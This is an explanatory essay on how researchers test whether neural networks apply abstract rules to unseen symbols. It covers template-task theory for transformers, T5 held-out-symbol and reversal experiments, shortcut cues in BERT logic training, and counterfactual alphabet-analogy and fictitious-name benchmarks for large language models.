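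A lazy network can get some answers right by using a statistical difference between identical and different pairs. The sum of all the numbers in a pair has twice the variance when the two lists are identical, because a large total in one list can't be offset by a small total in the other. If half the pairs are identical, answering "same" whenever the sum is far enough from zero gives about 58% accuracy with the best cut-off. This method never compares the lists, so a score of 58% on this task is above chance but isn't evidence that the network has learned a rule about sameness. Combining many such sums would raise the score.

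The success of rich MLPs doesn't contradict the theorem, because random lists of numbers are almost never exactly perpendicular. A new symbol nearly always overlaps slightly with the training symbols. Only the sign of f matters in this network, so even a small overlap can be enough for the network to succeed.

We also can't take one failed network as the baseline for its whole architecture. Caglar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio found that an MLP did no better than chance at judging whether two shapes, each made of five squares, were the same. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs generalised to new shapes on the same task when the training was rich enough, without the special ordering of examples that Gülçehre and Bengio had recommended.

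### Marcus's digits and shared weights

In Marcus's copying task, as in the problem with YY, one input unit is always 0 during training. Mitchell and Bowers (2021) used a five-digit version in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. They trained networks to copy the 16 even binary numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the 16 odd numbers, which end in 1. Over 100 runs, a fully connected network copied all the training numbers correctly but only 12% of the test numbers.

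A convolutional network copied 100% of the test numbers. Convolutional networks are common in image recognition, where the same object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they apply one small set of weights at every position. Whatever the network learns about one digit therefore also applies to the others, and the last digit no longer has its own untrained links.

The fully connected network can compute any function that this convolutional network can. The correct weights were therefore available to it, and it failed because of what training led it to learn. Researchers arguing for the third premise need to consider how a network learns as well as what it could represent.

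Mitchell and Bowers also tried a version of the infant experiment with patterns such as "ga ti ga" (ABA) and "ga ti ti" (ABB). They used one-hot codes and tested on words that never appeared in training. An ordinary network got 45% right, which is about chance, and a convolutional one got 100%. The convolutional network recorded the positions in which each word occurred. In "wo fe wo", the record for "wo" is 1, 0, 1, while in "wo fe fe" the record for "fe" is 0, 1, 1. The network shared its weights across words by scanning every record with the same two filters, and the strongest response determined the answer. A new word could produce the same record as a training word, so it didn't matter which word it was.

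Mitchell and Bowers compare this with an algebraic rule. A rule with variables appears once and applies to any word, while their network has a copy of the rule for every word. Replacing one word with another doesn't change the answer in either case. But the designers built this property into the network's architecture, so the test score can't show that the network discovered it from examples. The network learned only which pattern went with which label.

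People also rely on structure they recognise in the task. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a version in which each position has its own arbitrary symbols and the output puts them in a different order, so that !h*7@ might become 8j?:y. The underlying mapping is as simple as before, but people would find it much harder to extend to an unseen symbol. People succeed at Marcus's original task partly because they see that a 1 in the last place is the same as a 1 anywhere else. A one-hot code does not give a fully connected network this information.

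### Template tasks

Transformers need a separate analysis because attention compares tokens within an input. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) provide one in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, using what they call template tasks. A template is a string that can contain both ordinary tokens and placeholders called "wildcards". Replacing each wildcard with a token produces an example. Different wildcards must get different tokens, and none of these tokens may already appear in the template.

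For instance, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, because α and β would both be Q. It doesn't match QQSST either, because β would be S, which already appears in the template. Each template has a label, and a network generalises on unseen symbols if it gives approximately the right label to every string that matches a template, whichever tokens the string contains.

Judging whether two letters match is a task with two templates, αα with label +1 and αβ with label −1. Another pair of templates describes short programs that set one variable to 1 and another to −1, then print one of the variables. The label is the printed value, so the variables' names don't matter. Simple word problems and some visual puzzles in intelligence tests are also template tasks.

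Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that MLPs trained with standard algorithms fail on unseen symbols in these tasks, however many examples they receive. This supports Marcus's criticism, but the result is about symbols without useful overlap, so it doesn't apply to the random dense codes that Tong and Pehlevan used.

One-hot codes illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the training examples are AA and AB, and the new strings are CC and CD.

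| String | Positions that agree with AA | Positions that agree with AB | Do its own two letters match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 1 | yes |
| AB | 1 | 2 | no |
| CC | 0 | 0 | yes |
| CD | 0 | 0 | no |

An MLP's measure of similarity between strings depends only on how many positions agree. By this measure, CC and CD are equally unlike both training examples, so the network has no basis for giving them different labels. Attention makes the last column available because it scores how well tokens in the same string match each other. CC then resembles AA because each has two matching letters, even though the strings share no letters.

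For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the error on a string x that matches template z satisfies

|f̂(x) − f\*(z)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here f̂(x) is the network's output, f\*(z) is the correct label and n is the number of training examples. C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings, and δ is a small probability of failure that we can choose. In this formula, ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. To calculate it, we find the symbol that is most likely to replace a wildcard in any of the templates and divide 1 by that probability.

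The first term in the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, and the second shrinks as the symbols become more varied. For labels of +1 and −1, the network classifies correctly whenever its error is below 1. In the task with templates αα and αβ, if all m symbols are equally likely, ρ = m/2, so quadrupling the number of symbols halves the second term. Adding more examples with the same few symbols doesn't change the second term, so the theorem can't guarantee success from a large but repetitive training set. Researchers also can't use the theorem to calculate how many examples are enough, because the size of C is unknown.

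The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one extremely wide layer. Training changes only the final set of weights, and all earlier weights keep their random starting values. The network then bases its prediction for a new string on that string's similarity to each training example. With enough varied data, its answer for CC is approximately the average label of the training strings of the form αα.

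The network compares strings with its training examples, using a kind of similarity that ignores the names of the symbols. It seems wrong to call this variable binding, since the network doesn't assign C to a placeholder and then operate on it. On these tasks, a transformer can get arbitrarily close to perfect performance on unseen symbols by a form of matching, so the third premise is false if R is a procedure with variables and M is a transformer with varied training data. The result is still evidence against explanations that depend on particular letters.

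In *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, Guan and Bradic (2026) found that ρ is only a rough guide to whether the data are varied enough. Training strings that happen to share a letter may look alike, which can mislead the network. With ten symbols, two αα strings share a letter 10% of the time, an αα string and an αβ string 20% of the time, and two αβ strings about 38% of the time. A single measure of diversity doesn't capture these differences. Guan and Bradic show that two training sets can use every symbol equally often and have the same number of overlaps, yet lead to different performance on new symbols. Performance depends on which examples overlap and whether a few account for most of the overlaps.

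### Producing a symbol that training never used

In the tasks above, the network only has to choose among labels it saw during training. Copying a new symbol is harder because the network must also output that symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which a transformer trains on A → A, B → B and C → C and must then answer D when given D.

They prove that, in the limit of very large embeddings, a one-layer, attention-only transformer doesn't begin to learn this. Early training updates affect only the directions of the embeddings of A, B and C. In a large space, the random embedding of D is almost perpendicular to all three, so the updates barely change what the network does with D. The proof covers the start of training, but in experiments, performance on unseen symbols also got worse as the embeddings grew. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which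 lets the head pass a token's embedding straight through, fixed the problem in this simple case.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that this fix isn't enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols. They trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with the reasoning steps written out. The networks had to name the symbols in these steps. When the researchers replaced even one symbol with an unseen token, a standard transformer failed, either leaving the token out or writing a familiar one in its place.

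Part of the explanation lies in the lists of numbers that a transformer uses to score possible output tokens. Lazić and colleagues call these unembeddings, and in their networks they are the same lists as the input embeddings. Training lowers the scores of all tokens that never appear as answers, while weight decay, a standard penalty, pulls their unembeddings towards zero. As a result, the unembeddings of unseen tokens become almost identical. For ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance between two of them by at most

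1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of the penalty, η is the step size and r is the largest size that the network's final internal list can have. The remaining quantity, p, is the highest probability that the network gives to either unseen token on any training example. As the network learns not to produce these tokens, p approaches zero and the factor falls below one. The distance then keeps shrinking.

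Lazić and colleagues gave some networks extra attention heads for copying. When trained on enough different symbols, these networks could handle one unseen symbol, but only those trained on 9,600 symbols kept this ability throughout training. When all the symbols in a problem were unseen, the networks failed regardless of how many symbols they had trained on. Keeping the embeddings at their random starting values prevented this failure, because the unseen symbols then remained distinguishable.

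A failure on unseen symbols is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a rule. A network could have the right procedure for "if A then B" and still fail because it can't tell A from B. To conclude from a low score that a network has no rule, researchers need the reverse of the third premise, that the network would have succeeded if it had the rule.

### What pre-training adds

The baseline depends on the architecture and the encoding, so researchers can't reuse one from an MLP with one-hot inputs for a transformer. They also can't use the same transformer started from random weights as the baseline for a pre-trained one. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to distinguish strings of the form αβα from those of the form αββ, the pre-trained version did better than one that started from random weights. Some of the pre-trained model's attention heads already gave extra weight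 to matching tokens, much like the heads the researchers had modified by hand. These heads may explain the advantage, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The gap between the two versions measures what pre-training contributed, which may be a rule, a useful kind of similarity or both.

Testing a pre-trained model on tokens it has never seen may not be safer, because their embeddings can be more alike than those of ordinary tokens. Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how alike these tokens' embeddings were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the smallest model, the average was 0.78 for the unused tokens and 0.09 for a random selection of ordinary ones. In the largest model, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01.

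When fine-tuned on logic problems, the smallest model reached about 90% accuracy within 500 steps if the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. Familiar letters can therefore raise the score of a model that lacks the rule, because their embeddings carry over what the model learned elsewhere. Unused tokens can lower the score of a model that has the rule. Readers can judge how large either effect could be if researchers report how similar the test symbols' embeddings are to one another and to those of the training symbols.

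## Building a test when you choose the training data

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves choose which symbols appear in the examples and which answers go with them, so they can design a test on which a model that learned the rule would score differently from one that didn't. In 2022, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tried two such designs on T5. A held-out-symbol test keeps the rule but uses symbols absent from the fine-tuning examples. A reversal test keeps the symbols but switches which answer they go with. T5 is tiny by current standards, so its scores are outdated, but researchers still use both designs.

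### Four tasks with twenty letters

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues used a version of T5 with 220 million parameters and divided twenty letters into two groups, a to j and k to t. They chose single letters to limit the influence of what T5 had learned about words in pre-training. The strings were one to ten letters long, and each task had equal numbers of examples from its two classes.

| Task | Example from one class | Example from the other class |
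|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse | copy a b → a b | reverse a b → b a |
| Copy/reverse detection | a b, a b → 1 | a b, b a → 0 |
| Palindrome detection | a b a → 1 | a b b → 0 |
| Repetition detection (does any letter occur twice?) | a b a → 1 | a b c → 0 |

Each experiment used 8,000 examples to train the model, 2,000 to choose the best version from 20 passes through the training data, and 10,000 to test it. The two copy/reverse tasks excluded palindromes, because copying a palindrome gives the same result as reversing it.

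The held-out-symbol test trained T5 on strings of the letters a to j, then evaluated it on the same task with the letters k to t.

For the reversal test, each class had its own letters in training. In repetition detection, every string with a repetition used a to j, as in "a b a", and every string without one used k to t, as in "k l m". The test swapped the groups, so T5 had to answer 1 for "k l k" and 0 for "a b c". In the copying task, "copy" came with a to j in training and "reverse" with k to t, and the test swapped these pairings. The instruction still gave the right operation, so the swap would not affect a model that followed it.

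Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also varied a mixing ratio, the probability that a training example uses the other group's letters. At 1%, about 80 of the 8,000 training examples break the link between letters and classes, and at 10% about 800 do. The test strings always use the other group's letters.

### What the letters alone would score

If the mixing ratio is m, a learner that looks only at which group the letters come from gets a fraction 1 − m of the training examples right and none of the test examples. A learner with the rule gets all the examples in both sets right.

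| Mixing ratio | Letters only: training | Letters only: test | Rule: training | Rule: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without mixing, training scores can't distinguish the two learners. Even with 10% mixing, the rule improves the training score by only ten percentage points. Guessing would score 50% on the three detection tasks, so a test score near zero means that the model learned something systematic that leads to the wrong answer on the test.

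A learner without the rule has no such simple predicted score on the held-out-symbol test. Both classes use the same letters in training, so the letters alone don't identify the class. The learner's score on new letters depends on the embeddings of those letters and on any other cues in the strings.

### T5's scores

These are the proportions of test examples that T5 got right:

| Class | Held-out letters | Swap, no mixing | Swap, 1% mixing | Swap, 10% mixing |
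|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversing | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection: copies | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detection: reversals | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Palindromes | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Non-palindromes | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Strings with a repetition | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Strings without a repetition | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

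The scores on held-out letters show that the network isn't just using a list of answers tied to the letters a to j, but it could still be relying on similar embeddings or on heuristics that work equally well for any letters.

For example, a model could look for palindromes by checking only whether the first and last letters match. It would accept every palindrome and, if the other strings were random with lengths spread evenly from two to ten, correctly reject about 92% of them. T5's scores on new letters were similar, at 1.00 for palindromes and 0.90 for non-palindromes. With its training letters, it got 98% of non-palindromes right, so it probably did more than compare the ends. Testing it on strings such as "k l m k", which have matching ends but aren't palindromes, would show whether it relied on this check for new letters.

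In repetition detection, a model could often guess the answer from string length, because longer strings are more likely to repeat a letter. Suppose researchers draw lengths evenly from one to ten, draw letters at random from a group of ten, and keep equal numbers of strings with and without a repetition. Answering "repetition" for every string of five or more letters would then be right about 86% of the time, whichever group the letters came from. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues don't report how lengths were distributed within each class, so the baseline for their test may have been different. T5's average of 98% is well above 86%, but a model that scored 86% would have seemed to generalise substantially even if it had compared no letters.

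In the reversal test without mixing, scores on all three detection tasks were between 0.00 and 0.10, close to the score predicted for a learner that uses only the letters. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues don't find this surprising. The rule "strings of a to j get a 1" fits the training data as well as the intended rule does.

Mixing makes the intended rule fit better. Copy/reverse detection recovered with 1% mixing and palindrome detection with 10%, but repetition detection never rose above 0.30. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that repetition is harder because the matching letters can be anywhere in the string, while the other two tasks require comparing letters in fixed positions. They have no explanation for why palindrome detection needed more mixing than copy/reverse detection.

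The training scores for repetition detection suggest that T5 relied mostly on the letters and didn't even memorise the roughly 800 exceptions. If, with 10% mixing, T5 got every ordinary training example right and the swapped ones right only as often as in the test, its training score would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.93 for strings with a repetition and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.91 for strings without one. Its actual training scores were also 0.93 and 0.91.

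T5 scored 0.75 on copying and 0.72 on reversing without any mixing, which matches neither prediction. Choosing at random between the two operations would score 0.50, so the instruction evidently had some influence, though the letters still interfered. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues think T5 did better here than on the detection tasks because it used its input and output as an external memory.

### Preference and ability

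T5 can learn to detect repetitions, despite its result on the reversal test. The same pre-trained model, fine-tuned on strings of a to j, scored 0.96 and 1.00 on strings of k to t. The reversal result suggests that when the letters also predict the answer, the model tends to learn the letters instead because they are the easier cue. The test therefore measures which cue the model tends to learn, and this depends on the training data as well as the model.

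Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated preference from ability more carefully, using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. In one of their 20 tasks, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither feature. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The researchers first ran control experiments to check that a model could learn each feature when only that feature predicted the answer.

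These experiments used models pre-trained on between one million and about 30 billion words. Most could learn both kinds of feature, but they generally relied on the superficial one. When the training data contained no counterexamples, only the model with 30 billion words used the grammatical feature with some regularity, and even that model often used the superficial one. The models with a billion words switched to the grammatical feature once between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples contradicted the superficial cue. Those with 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. More pre-training therefore changed which feature the models used, even where they could already learn both.

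How hard each feature is to learn helps predict which one a network will use. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this difficulty by training a network to detect one feature at a time and recording how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels using the network's predictions. A feature that the network learns quickly needs few bits.

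In one experiment, a small recurrent network read sequences of ten numbers. The misleading cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits. When the correct feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 300 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. When the correct feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took nearly 400,000 bits, the network failed even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue. Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship when they fine-tuned T5, BERT and other pre-trained models on grammatical tasks.

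This makes T5's failure to detect repetition less puzzling. Recognising a letter's group is very easy, while finding a repetition means comparing many pairs of letters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) similarly found that image networks can rely on a readily available cue even when another cue predicts the answer better.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning and can read all of it at every step. Such a model can represent the correct rule, but training may favour a simpler shortcut that uses text from outside the current subtask and fails when that text changes. Solving each subtask in a separate context prevents this failure by removing the irrelevant text.

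If there was no mixing, passing a reversal test is good evidence that the model's choice of answer doesn't depend on the letters, because a model that relied on resemblance to the training examples would answer wrongly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports passes of this kind by networks trained from scratch on large vocabularies. But every letter in the test is familiar, so a pass doesn't show that the model could handle a new one. T5 could have learned to copy each of the twenty letters separately and used the instruction only to choose their order.

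With mixing, the training data include the same kind of examples as the test. T5 could therefore have scored about 0.90 on palindromes with 10% mixing by learning the task twice, once for each group of letters. Researchers could check this by mixing only some of the letters in each group and testing the model on the others.

### Cues that nobody planted

In the T5 study, the researchers planted the misleading cue and knew how to reverse it. But cues can also arise from the task itself, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They trained BERT on logic problems made up of facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, then sad") and a query (whether Alice is sad). The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and the answer doesn't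 depend on what they mean.

A procedure called forward chaining solves these problems. It finds every rule whose conditions are all among the known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. To prove that BERT can carry out this procedure, Zhang and colleagues worked out suitable weights themselves. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer carries out one round of reasoning. With these weights, BERT solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer. The training problems needed at most six, so if BERT fails on them after training, the failure must come from what it learned rather than from its architecture.

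Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. In Rule-Priority sampling, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In Label-Priority sampling, they first decided which adjectives were true of Alice and then drew facts and rules consistent with that. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, but with different frequencies. Each data set contained 560,000 problems, divided equally by the number of reasoning steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

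| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining works equally well with any method of sampling the problems, so BERT can't have been using it. When trained on both kinds of problem, BERT scored high on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority sampling slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, its score on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

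One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable, so a query is more likely to be true when the problem has more rules. Among Rule-Priority problems, about half the queries were true in those with 38 rules, and 92.7% were true in those with 80.

To find out whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the Rule-Priority data in which, for each number of rules up to 80, half the queries were true. On this balanced data, the original Rule-Priority model's score on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training on the balanced data raised the six-step score on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had therefore used the number of rules, but removing this cue solved only a small part of the problem.

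### Why some cues always remain

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing many cues together is too expensive. If a proportion p of the problems in some group are true, with p above one half, balancing the group means keeping all the false problems and an equal number of true ones. To end up with as many problems as before, researchers need to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. For Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5.5. If the problems must also have a certain average rule length, p rises to 0.975 and k to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, p is 0.991 and k is about 56. These figures are for balancing one combination of values, and other combinations may cost more.

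Researchers can also balance problems as they generate them. Lazić and colleagues generated their logic problems by a method similar to Rule-Priority sampling, except that they chose a true query with probability 0.5. If researchers do this separately for every set of facts and rules, leaving out sets from which every adjective follows, then the number of facts, the number of rules, their average length and any combination of these carry no information about the answer. This removes all three of Zhang and colleagues' cues with little extra work, provided that the researchers don't reintroduce them by selecting problems afterwards, for instance by number of steps.

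Cues that involve the query would remain. For example, a query is more likely to be true if many rules have it as their conclusion. A model could also search for proofs of up to two steps and answer "false" if it finds none. This heuristic will do well on any data set with plenty of short proofs. So Zhang and colleagues are right that researchers can't remove every cue, but the main reason is that parts of the correct procedure are themselves useful cues, not the effort required.

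You can also change what the model learns to produce. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, reproduced BERT's failure and then trained BART, a transformer of similar size that generates text, on the same problems with proofs added. BART still relied on cues when it wrote out a whole proof before the answer. After training this way on Rule-Priority problems, it scored 84.5% on other Rule-Priority problems and 75.2% on Label-Priority problems.

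They then trained BART only to choose the next rule, while a conventional program applied it and updated the facts. This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test problems. The number of rules probably matters less here because it is a poor predictor of which rule to apply next.

The remaining errors suggest that the meanings of the adjectives still had some influence. The most common error was to produce a rule that wasn't in the problem. In one case, BART wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless". Forward chaining gives no reason to confuse the two words, but a pre-trained model is likely to have similar embeddings for them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes training problems that avoid this by using new random strings as predicates in each problem. The order of the axioms is also random, so a model can't use familiar words or positions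 to guess the answer.

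## Testing a language model whose training data you did not choose

Researchers who fine-tune T5 on the letters a to j know that k to t are new to the task. Someone who tests a finished commercial model cannot be sure that a puzzle is new to it, because developers train these models on a large part of the public web and rarely publish the data. The training text may already contain the puzzle, or one very like it, along with the answer.

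Testers take a task that the model does well, change something that the rule for solving it doesn't depend on, and check whether the score falls. In a counterfactual task, they change a convention, such as the order of the alphabet, so that remembered answers become wrong. Other tests keep the convention and change names, wording or layout. The score should stay about the same if the model applies the rule, and fall if it relies on resemblance to its training text.

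This reasoning assumes that the change makes the task less familiar but no harder. Most disagreement about these tests is over that assumption.

### The reordered alphabet

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a small, tidy setting for studying how people draw analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and to 57 undergraduates. The puzzles used six transformations:

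| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem without training on the task, and the three psychologists concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

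But the alphabet in its usual order is all over the web. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 of its letters, or replaced it with a row of symbols that aren't letters. If b and u swap places, for example, the alphabet starts a u c d e, and a u c d changes to a u c e. Every prompt included the whole alphabet, even the ordinary one. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and recruited 263 people online to solve the same kinds of problem.

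Lewis and Mitchell also ran comprehension checks to test whether a model had grasped the changed convention. They printed an alphabet and asked which letter came after, or before, a given one. When the letters involved had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 95% on the next letter and 75% on the previous one. GPT-3 scored 82% on the next letter, but was no longer available when they added the question about the previous letter.

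On the simplest analogies, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the changed ones, especially the symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those with a reversed string or an irrelevant x between the letters. With three such complications, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%, and the alphabet made little difference to either. Scores that low with the ordinary alphabet can't drop much further, so only the easier problems are much use for measuring the effect of changing it.

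GPT-4 scored perfectly on the next-letter check, so its errors on the analogies didn't come from misunderstanding "next" in the new alphabet. But the check covers only one step in solving an analogy. A model must also work out what changed in the first string and find the corresponding place in the second.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the solver had no rule. Given that f g h i changes to f g h j, someone might change e f g h to e f g j, because "replace the last letter with j" fits the example. The scoring counts this answer as an error.

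### Was counting the problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the reordered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. On their account, the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list.

They used a single scrambled alphabet that Damian Hodel and Jevin West had introduced in another critique. It begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e. Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and p d i c has to change in the same way. Numbered by their positions in this alphabet, the letters in the example go from 6, 7, 8, 9 to 6, 7, 8, 10. The second string is 21, 22, 23, 24, so it should become 21, 22, 23, 25, or p d i s. Other problems had an interval of two, meaning that the relevant letters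 were two places apart.

Webb and colleagues gave these problems to 196 people, to GPT-4, and to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. People did much better than ordinary GPT-4 and about as well as the version with code. That version used code only to find the positions of letters, and did so without being told to. About 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

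This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the analogy once it had the positions, if we count the model and its code tool as one system. It is weaker evidence that counting had been the obstacle. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Writing out the steps might have helped even without a program to number the letters. The version with code also attempted only 120 problems, so a difference of several percentage points from people could easily go undetected.

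Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation altogether. A solver can see that n comes after t in a printed list without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They also note that code helped less with fixing and sorting sequences, where converting letters to numbers is less useful. Their comprehension checks support them for intervals of one, since GPT-4 could find the next letter without code. With an interval of two, the solver has to keep track of how many places to move, so counting is a more plausible obstacle.

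Another of their experiments is harder to explain by counting. It used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with a pattern to complete:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | ? |

Webb and colleagues had invented this task for their 2023 study, so the models could not have met it before. Lewis and Mitchell tried replacing the digits with other symbols, and separately tried moving the blank to a random position:

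| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

This result partly supports each side. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to the models' scores, as we'd expect if they used a rule such as "the same item fills each row". But a rule of that kind also works wherever the blank is, and the models' scores fell by about 33 points when it moved. GPT-4 had apparently understood the format, since it correctly identified the position of the blank in all nine versions of a simple grid. GPT-3.5 did so in six of the nine. GPT-4's method therefore seems to have worked with different symbols but depended on the layout.

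### The same alphabet in 2026

The dispute was about models that are now obsolete. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on the scrambled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' reply. Each model configuration attempted 100 problems for each of the six transformations at each of two intervals, or 1,200 in total.

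| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In the earlier study, people scored 51.5% at an interval of two. Four of the five models beat that, and GPT-5.4, which is older than OpenAI's current models, made hardly any mistakes. Long and colleagues don't describe a code tool in their set-up. So it is no longer true that language models in general fail when the alphabet changes.

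Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much each model lost from the change. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which could have scored at most 0.83 percentage points higher at an interval of one and 2.67 higher at an interval of two before reaching 100%. It matters a lot for GLM-5.3, because a score of 29.50% could reflect an unfamiliar alphabet or a general weakness at such puzzles.

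Accuracy also varied widely between transformations, which the averages don't show. At an interval of two, Qwen3.8-27B fixed only 3% of the faulty sequences, though it averaged about 75% on the other five transformations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on sorting, at 30%. A model with a general grasp of the new order that it could apply to any operation shouldn't be this uneven. But fixing a sequence also requires finding the letter that doesn't belong, and that might be the step that fails.

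Accuracy also depends on a model's settings. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at an interval of one, about ten points lower than at high effort. Long and colleagues ran the other four models only at their default settings, so different settings might have changed those scores too. They also caution that you can't tell from accuracy how a model reached its answers, right or wrong.

### Fictitious names

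A model can also draw on familiar facts when asked to reason about a text. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers. The replacements had to keep the text coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if an article reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

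All nine models in the study did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine, went from 95.67% to 92.30% over all the questions, which means it made 1.78 times as many errors.

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the models remembered the real answers and gave them instead of reading the text. They counted how often a wrong answer about a fictitious article was the right answer for the original. On the reasoning questions, this happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of errors, so familiarity helped the models in some way other than supplying the answer.

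It may not have helped with reasoning in particular, because scores also fell on questions whose answers are stated outright in the text. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on each kind of question, and OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 8.1 points on the reasoning questions and 9.3 on the others. These models may just have more trouble finding or copying unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides better evidence of an effect on reasoning, since it lost 7.8 points on the reasoning questions and 3.1 on the others, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant.

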